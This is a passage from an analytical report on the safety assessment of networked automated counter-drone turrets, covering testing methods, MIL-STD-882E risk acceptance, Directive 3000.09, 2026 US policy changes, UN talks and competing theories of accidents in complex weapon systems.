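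A proof can only show that the design follows its specification, and the specification may itself be dangerous. A proof would have confirmed that Patriot's automatic mode worked as its engineers intended, but the battery would still have shot down White's Hornet.

Fault trees let engineers combine the failure rates of parts that they can test separately. A turret designer can assume, as fuze engineers do, that the software always fails and rely on hardware to prevent an unintended discharge, but the safety switch prevents this only while it is off. For an unintended engagement, if the designer assumes that the classifier always fails, only identification friend or foe (IFF), a second sensor or the operator can distinguish a friendly drone from a hostile one.

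Simulation can produce 300,000 turret-days in an afternoon, but it only tests situations that somebody thought to include. Suppose that on one day in 10,000 the turret meets a situation missing from the simulator, and that it fires by accident on a tenth of those days. Those situations alone would cause accidental firing on 1 day in 100,000, even if the turret never made a mistake in the simulator. A simulation of one Patriot battery, for example, would not have included interference from neighbouring batteries unless the programmers already knew about it.

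The last addition is to release a few weapons and watch them closely. An army can start with the triggers disconnected and record each time a turret would have fired. With 200 turrets, a month of this gives 6,000 turret-days without danger to anyone. It also reveals near misses, which are much more common than accidents and so easier to count. If the turrets would have fired at 12 friendly drones during the month, the army learns that it has a problem before anyone dies. But this trial can't reveal faults in the trigger itself or show how others on the network would react to real shots.

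All five methods work less well for weapons that contain learned classifiers or that react to each other.

| Evidence | Difficulty with a learned classifier | Difficulty with interacting weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | Retraining can change the response to any image | The record may come from weapons that worked alone |
| Formal proof | Nobody can define a Shahed exactly in terms of pixels | The combinations of states multiply with each weapon |
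| Fault tree | The error rate changes with the weather and with what flies past | One firing changes the chance of the next |
| Simulation | Artificial images may lack the details that cause mistakes | It has to reproduce interference, delays and crews' reactions |
| Limited release | New types of drone may appear after the trial | A few weapons may not set each other off, while many would |

A trial with only a few turrets can miss a severe risk in a larger network. Suppose that each accidental firing has a 0.5 percent chance of setting off each other turret on the network. In a trial with ten turrets, each firing causes 9 × 0.005 = 0.045 more firings on average, so the testers would probably never see a cascade. With 200 of the same turrets, each firing causes 199 × 0.005 = 0.995 more, just below the threshold of 1 at which a cascade can spread through much of the network. An army could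 reduce this danger by connecting turrets only in groups no larger than the one it tested.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

No combination of methods brings the risk to zero, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the standard MIL-STD-882E, the American military ranks each hazard by the severity of the worst credible accident and by its probability over the life of the item. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or totally and permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical accident could cause permanent partial disability or put three or more people in hospital. A marginal accident could cause an injury that keeps someone off work for at least a day, and a negligible accident could cause only lesser injuries.

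The standard suggests numerical limits for each level of probability, which a programme can adapt.

| Probability over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
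| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The programme manager may accept a medium or low risk. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, decides whether to accept a serious risk, and the service's top acquisition official decides whether to accept a high one. Representatives of the troops who will use the weapon must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

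The hypothetical turret has a 3.6 percent chance of firing by accident in ten years, and the accident could kill someone. Its likelihood is therefore rated probable and its severity catastrophic, which together make it a high risk. To reduce the risk to medium, engineers would have to get the lifetime chance of an accidental firing below one in a million.

The matrix works poorly for networks because its top severity level covers both one death and several hundred. Suppose engineers make each turret ten times safer. The chance that a given turret fires by accident in ten years falls to about 0.36 percent, which the matrix still rates as a high risk. If 5 percent of those firings come from a fault that affects every turret, the chance of a mass firing is about 0.018 percent. The matrix classes that probability as remote and the mass firing as only a serious risk, so a more junior official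 may accept it. A programme could correct this by adding a severity level for mass casualties, since the standard allows programmes to adapt the matrix.

The standard treats software separately because past data cannot supply a failure probability for a software function. Engineers instead rank each function by the severity of the accident it could cause and by how much control it has over dangerous hardware. A program that can fire a gun before anyone can intervene belongs in the most demanding class. Its developers have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out thorough safety tests. If they don't do this work, the risk counts as high. Even full compliance doesn't give a failure rate, because it measures how carefully the developers worked.

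The standard also sets an order of preference for safeguards. Designers should first try to remove the hazard, then add safety devices, then add warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. An end-stop that physically limits how far the gun can turn therefore ranks above a rule against turning it too far.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, applies MIL-STD-882E to American weapons that select or engage targets automatically. It is the main American policy on accidents with such weapons, but it does not bind other countries, including Ukraine.

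The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This covers more than mistaken identity, since a burst from a broken gun could also qualify. Designers have to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that lead to such engagements. "Minimise" here means to reduce the risk "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive gives no number and leaves standards for reliability and safety to the Pentagon's research and testing officials.

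Every weapon it covers must go through realistic tests of its hardware and software, including a search for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, further changes need testing to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features. Each new operating state may need its own tests. If a change alters how the system moves from one state to another, testers may have to repeat operational tests on the whole system. Such tests should examine transitions like Patriot's move from standby to ready.

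Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data. This helps developers correct a dangerous error or enable the weapon to recognise a new drone, but after each change, fewer of the earlier test results still apply. The directive calls for both speed and confidence but gives no method for balancing them.

In the United States, autonomous weapons usually need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can require a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

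Many automated turrets would not need this approval. The directive exempts weapons that a person supervises and that defend a staffed installation against objects, such as drones, when an attack is too fast or too large for other methods. The exemption covers networked defences even when the weapon is not at the installation it defends. A turret defending an American base against Shahed drones would probably qualify. It would still need testing, and officials would have to record why it was exempt.

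The exemption makes sense for defences that armed forces have used for decades, but it removes the most senior level of review from the weapons most likely to share faults. The exemption depends on the operator being able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A Phalanx could fire 150 rounds in the two seconds its operator might take to react. Whether those rounds cause unacceptable damage depends on what lies in the line of fire, which can change after officials have granted the exemption.

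Weapons that fire only at targets an operator has selected are also exempt, as long as nobody intends them to work autonomously. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which could reportedly complete a mission by themselves but whose operators make the final decision to engage. For weapons like these, the difference between exempt and non-exempt may be a rule or a setting. Commanders need new approval before changing how they use a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. Tests in which a person approved every shot would be poor evidence of how the weapon behaves without that approval.

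The article also raises the possibility that autonomy will lie less in single weapons than in "a larger mesh" of connected platforms. Reviewers who assess one weapon at a time could then approve every weapon in a network without examining how they affect each other.

### The directive and the testing offices in December 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive and requires a review every year after that. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle since its introduction in 2012. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the January 2023 edition is the latest confirmed text.

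The memorandum called for military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defined reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to keep performing outside the intended conditions. Both matter when a classifier is used in fog. The memorandum also ordered that standard methods for testing AI be ready by early October, and proposed a test range if Congress provides the money. But it told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and it set no limit on accidental engagements.

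Congress may write some of the rules into law. According to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would codify the directive's reviews and set criteria for testing. Covered weapons would need a way for people to intervene or end an engagement, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help with the statistics more than anything else in the bill, because several armed services could pool their experience. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

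A later text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones. Linked automatic guns closely fit that description. The text was still a bill on that date.

While Congress considered new testing duties, the offices responsible for them were shrinking. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons and, under Directive 3000.09, sets the standards for retesting after a change. The Senate bill would also make the director's office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected and rarely fail. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46. According to Liang, the Pentagon's next budget request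 proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

A separate Pentagon office has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022. An audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The directive requires weapons with AI to follow the department's principles for responsible AI, but the GAO found that the projects it surveyed, which included target recognition, did not always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Neither finding shows that a particular weapon is unsafe, but fewer staff may struggle to test weapons well as the Pentagon tries to field many more of them, and faster.

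Pressure for speed is especially strong in drone defence. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth, in a memo dated 5 November 2026, told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to the task force in charge. Delay is a risk, since a drone can kill people while a weapon awaits approval. But an official who has to report every refusal, but not near misses, will tend to approve requests. The near-miss record in the Senate bill would allow a fairer comparison between the risk of delay and the risk of accidents.

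### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. A group of government experts has met since 2017 and decides by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Its latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

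Just Security reported in July that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their main goals, partly because governments disagreed about how to define the weapons. The UN had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Even if the November conference adopted a new protocol to the convention, it could not be in force by then, because a protocol takes effect only six months after 20 countries accept it.

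In 2019 the group agreed on guiding principles that call for risk assessments and measures to reduce risk throughout design, development, testing and deployment. Its 2023 report lists training for operators and limits on the types of target a weapon may engage and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. A limit on scale could restrict how many linked weapons one fault can reach. A time limit could be permission that expires.

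These points are not legally binding, and they set no maximum failure rate or minimum amount of testing. A country could test a turret for only a week and still claim to have followed them.

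## The dispute over whether such accidents are inevitable

Safety standards and approval rules are based on the assumption that enough care can reduce the risk of an accident to a level someone will accept. One school of disaster researchers thinks complicated, fast-acting systems will always have a serious accident eventually, while another thinks a well-run organisation can avoid one. A more recent study traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy software. Some analysts think critics exaggerate the danger of automated weapons.

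### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The theory concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that a system of this kind will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. By "normal" he meant that such accidents result from the system's design, not that they are frequent.

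Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) describes how this happened at Three Mile Island. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it was closed. A pressure valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

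Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, because each adds parts that can fail or interact. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for safety broke off, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the core to melt. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that a backup can encourage people to take risks. The Forrestal's crews took such a risk by skipping one safety step and relying on the other.

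The political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly secret archives to apply the theory to American nuclear weapons. *Limits of safety*, a summary of this research, adds that people in these organisations learn less than they should from accidents and near-accidents because they have their own interests to protect.

Learning matters because "inevitable" is true only under certain conditions. If the chance of an accident stays at 1 percent a year, it reaches 63 percent over a century and keeps approaching certainty. But suppose engineers learn enough to cut the yearly chance by a tenth every year. The expected number of accidents over all future years is then

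0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1

and there is about a 90 percent chance that the accident never happens. Whether an accident is inevitable therefore depends on whether an organisation removes old risks faster than it adds new ones.

The 2003 shootdown of the Navy Hornet fits Perrow's theory better than any other accident with automated weapons. Interference created a false track that several crews seemed to confirm, an order to prepare led to a launch, and the interceptor hit a real jet. Most of the other accidents were simpler. The gun at Lohatla had a weakness already seen in another country, and the Taiwanese missile could launch because someone had plugged in too many connectors. Ordinary engineering and supervision could have prevented both accidents.

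Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's account of complexity and coupling but reject his pessimism. In their view, he considered only one remedy, adding backups, while the best ones make a system simpler or loosen its connections. They also point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. End-stops and burst limits likewise reduce the harm from an accidental firing, whatever its cause.

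### Many identical weapons failing at once

Scharre extends Perrow's argument to autonomous weapons by asking how much damage one could do before a person corrected it. He compares two radar-attacking weapons, the HARM missile, which flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that someone has chosen, and the Harpy drone, which can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same fault in their targeting software, the Harpy would have far more opportunity to find a wrong target. A reusable drone with several missiles could hit several wrong targets on one flight.

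By this measure a single machine-gun turret is fairly limited, since it cannot move and a 100-round belt lasts 11 seconds. Scharre is mainly concerned about the combined damage from all weapons of one type, because a software flaw in one is probably in all of them. He argues that human soldiers carry less of this risk because they differ from each other. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

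Two incidents give this some support. One Patriot crew held fire on a Hornet, while another shot down the Hornet flying with it and killed the pilot. The captain of the Sides judged the Iranian airliner harmless, while the captain of the Vincennes shot it down. But people differ less when they have the same training, orders and displays, and the Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same computer.

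No fault is known to have made many automated weapons fire together. In the nearest case in Scharre's report, the computers of eight F-22 fighters all shut down as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first Pacific deployment. Testers had not discovered that the software would fail there. The case shows that one flaw can affect a whole group of weapons within a short time, although this one disabled the aircraft and did not make them fire.

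### Organisations with very few accidents

High reliability theory starts from organisations that handle dangerous technology with few disasters. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Before each landing, the crew must adjust four engines, which brake the arresting cables, to the aircraft's weight. A wrong setting can tear off the aircraft's hook or let it roll into the sea. Up to a dozen people listen in on the settings. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the Enterprise 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, and there was no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. For the whole fleet, Rochlin and colleagues estimated about one serious error in a million settings.

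They credited constant retraining, crew members who knew each other's jobs, and repeated cross-checks. Even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to halt flying, without asking permission, if something looked dangerous, and nobody punished sailors who were wrong.

A rocket accident on the Enterprise had killed 28 people in 1969, so the ship's later record is some evidence that a military organisation can learn. But safe landings don't prove that a ship handles its weapons safely. *Organizing for Reliability* also notes that the original research covered parts of larger organisations, and that these parts were not necessarily typical of the whole.

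Dulac and colleagues object that the researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert flights and had no competing goal as important as safety. The equipment was also well understood. Rochlin and colleagues themselves wrote that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in wartime. They saw risks rise on one carrier after the Navy cut its preparation by only two weeks.

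Few of the conditions on a carrier hold for cheap turrets that an army builds quickly during a war.

| Condition on a peacetime carrier | Turrets defending a city in wartime |
|---|---|
| Stable, well-understood equipment | Software has to change as new types of drone appear |
| Work that can wait | A raid cannot be postponed |
| Long preparation before full operations | Every week of preparation leaves a gap in the defence |
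| Many people checking each step | Armies buy turrets partly to save people |
| Anyone can call a halt | Possible, if every crew has a switch that works without the network |
| Staff report mistakes freely | Possible, if the software records every false alarm and commanders don't punish crews for them |

Turrets have one advantage over carriers, because computers can record everything a turret does. But Maas (2018) warns in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* that for some AI systems nobody may know what a near-accident looks like. If a turret briefly labels a bird as a drone and then corrects itself, its operators may never notice.

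Even the carriers' error rate would be too high for a large network. If 200 turrets each scan 100 harmless objects a day, the network makes 20,000 classifications. With one wrong firing per million classifications, it would fire at something harmless about every 50 days.

The theory's supporters also cite the US Navy's submarines, which have an excellent safety record. But in February 2001, the submarine Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship off Hawaii and sank it, killing nine people. According to APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety, crew members whose job was to question the captain did not, and a highly reliable culture became unreliable within hours.

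Scharre sees variation between people as a protection, but UNIDIR notes that highly reliable organisations try to reduce it. Uniform drills prevent individual slips, but if the drill itself is wrong, as it was for the Patriot crews, everyone makes the same error.

### Faults that begin with the purchase

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that both theories focus too late in a system's life, on the people who operate it after it enters service. Officials and contractors make many of the decisions that matter for safety years earlier, when they decide what the software should do. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which contractors finish the requirements, design and programming in turn. Users try the software only near the end, when changes are difficult and expensive.

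Ding used process tracing, a method that follows the chain of decisions behind an event and checks which theory's predictions match it. He chose three accidents that others had often attributed to complexity or poor training, and one success. His evidence included declassified documents and interviews with contractors and officials.

| Case | What Ding found |
|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | An engineer had argued in the 1970s for a display of whether aircraft were climbing or descending, but the contractor did not include it |
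| Patriot, 2003 | Training exercises had revealed the trouble with friend-or-foe identification, but nobody had fixed it |
| Destroyer John S. McCain, 2017 | Ten sailors died in a collision after confusion over touch-screen steering, which the Navy had developed without consulting its own specialists in how people use equipment |
| Kabul airlift, 2021 | An Air Force software unit worked with users and fixed an overloaded flight-planning program within 12 hours |

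The Vincennes case shows how hard it can be to choose between theories. According to one reconstruction, Aegis gave the airliner's track a new number and reused the old one for a Navy jet that was landing, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft descending. A follower of Perrow could call this a freak interaction. Ding argues that designers should have foreseen the confusion, or at least made the system warn its operators when it changed a number.

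His explanation also fits the Gettysburg shootdown, since the Navy had been sending ships to sea with faults in their identification equipment. It fits less well where no software chose the target, though before the Lohatla accident the manufacturer had similarly failed to pass on what it knew about the broken pin.

Four cases cannot show how often the waterfall method leads to accidents. Other cruisers used Aegis software from the same programme and never shot down an airliner. The Kabul program planned flights and did not fire weapons. Ding acknowledges that only one operation demonstrated the program's success.

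Ukraine's turrets should do well by his standard, because Sky Sentinel went into combat testing while its developers were still improving it, so they can change the design early in response to soldiers' complaints. But frequent updates can spread new errors just as quickly, so the army would still have to release each update in stages.

### The case that the danger is overstated

In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report for the American research organisation CNA, Lewis (2018) concludes that the most common fears about AI carry little real risk in military operations. Some of those fears assume a machine with general, human-like intelligence. The report cites an estimate that such machines were 50 to 250 years away, which now looks far too long. However, a turret's image classifier doesn't need general intelligence to work or to fail.

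His stronger argument is that armed forces never use a weapon by itself. Before anyone fires, lawyers and testers have reviewed the weapon, commanders have set rules, and planners have decided where it will operate. He gives the example of Afghanistan, where international forces changed their planning and guidance to protect civilians. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure, and the forces caused fewer civilian casualties.

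This wider process can also prevent accidents with turrets. If an air force keeps its fighters out of the turrets' zone, a turret cannot shoot one down, however poor its classifier. But failures in the process helped cause the Tornado shootdown. Planners had drawn air routes without considering the Patriots' positions, and the battery lacked communications and identification codes. In a turret engagement lasting five seconds, nobody outside the control room can correct a mistake, so nearly all the outside checks have to work beforehand.

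Lewis accepts that automated weapons carry serious risks, including lost communications, operators who trust a system too much and software that behaves differently after testing. He disagrees with Scharre largely about how much protection existing military procedures provide.

### Deaths that automation may prevent

Lewis also argues that AI could save civilians, for example by helping soldiers mistake fewer of them for fighters. He discusses an ethical standard under which a machine is acceptable if it endangers civilians less than a human soldier would. Humans also make mistakes, as the Vincennes shootdown showed.

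For turrets, the largest benefit would probably come from stopping more drones. The net number of lives saved in a year is

*D* × *k* − *A*

where *D* is the number of extra drones the turrets stop compared with the alternative, *k* is the average number of deaths each would have caused, and *A* is the number of extra accidental deaths. Suppose that 200 turrets stop 100 more drones a year than crewed guns would, and that each of those drones would have killed 0.05 people on average. The turrets then save five lives. The hypothetical machine-gun network would accidentally hit about 0.2 people a year, so even if every hit were fatal, its accidents would have to be 25 times as costly to cancel the benefit.

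These figures are invented. *D* is close to zero if another layer of defence would have stopped the same drones, and it is zero in a city that nobody is attacking, where a turret in automatic mode can only do harm. An average also hides the possibility of a rare accident that kills dozens of people at once.

An army would have to compare automation with people doing the same work to find out whether it is safer. The Patriot's friendly-fire rate varies widely depending on what is counted. Scharre puts friendly-fire shootdowns at 18 percent of engagements, while Ding gets 25 percent by including the F-16 that fired on a battery. The coalition flew 41,000 flights, so the two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 flights.

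Lewis proposes using operational data, as analysts did in Afghanistan when they found that drones were more prone to cause civilian casualties than crewed aircraft. For turrets, crews could decide whether to fire while the software recorded what it would have done with the same objects. Reviewers could then check both sets of decisions against the recordings. If either the crews or the software would wrongly fire at 1 harmless object in 10,000 and the other at 2, about 230,000 objects would usually be enough to detect the difference. Two hundred turrets that each recorded 100 objects a day would reach that number in about 12 days, though repeated sightings of the same birds would lengthen the trial. The trial could not measure the risk of a mass firing, which might not occur for thousands of years.

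### What would count against each position

The positions make different predictions about large turret networks, so good accident records could weaken some of them.

| Position | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accident theory | Tightly linked turrets have more accidents than separate ones, often from combinations nobody listed | Linked turrets do no worse, and most accidents have one simple cause |
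| Scharre's extension | Wrong firings come in clusters, especially without human approval | Errors stay with single turrets even when all run the same software |
| High reliability theory | Units with the same turret have very different accident rates, lowest where training and reporting are best | Training and reporting make little difference |
| Ding's theory | Most accidents involve problems that users could have identified during development | Early and regular contact between users and developers does not reduce accidents |
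| Lewis's view | Planning and rules stop most software errors from hurting anyone | Networks with strong outside checks harm as many people as those without |

The two older theories are hard to refute by studying a single network. If it runs for 20 years without a disaster, a follower of Perrow can say one is still to come. If it has a disaster, a supporter of high reliability theory can say the organisation was no longer highly reliable, as with the Greeneville. Comparing many units over the same period would be a fairer test, provided researchers rated each unit's training, reporting and links between weapons before they looked at its accidents.
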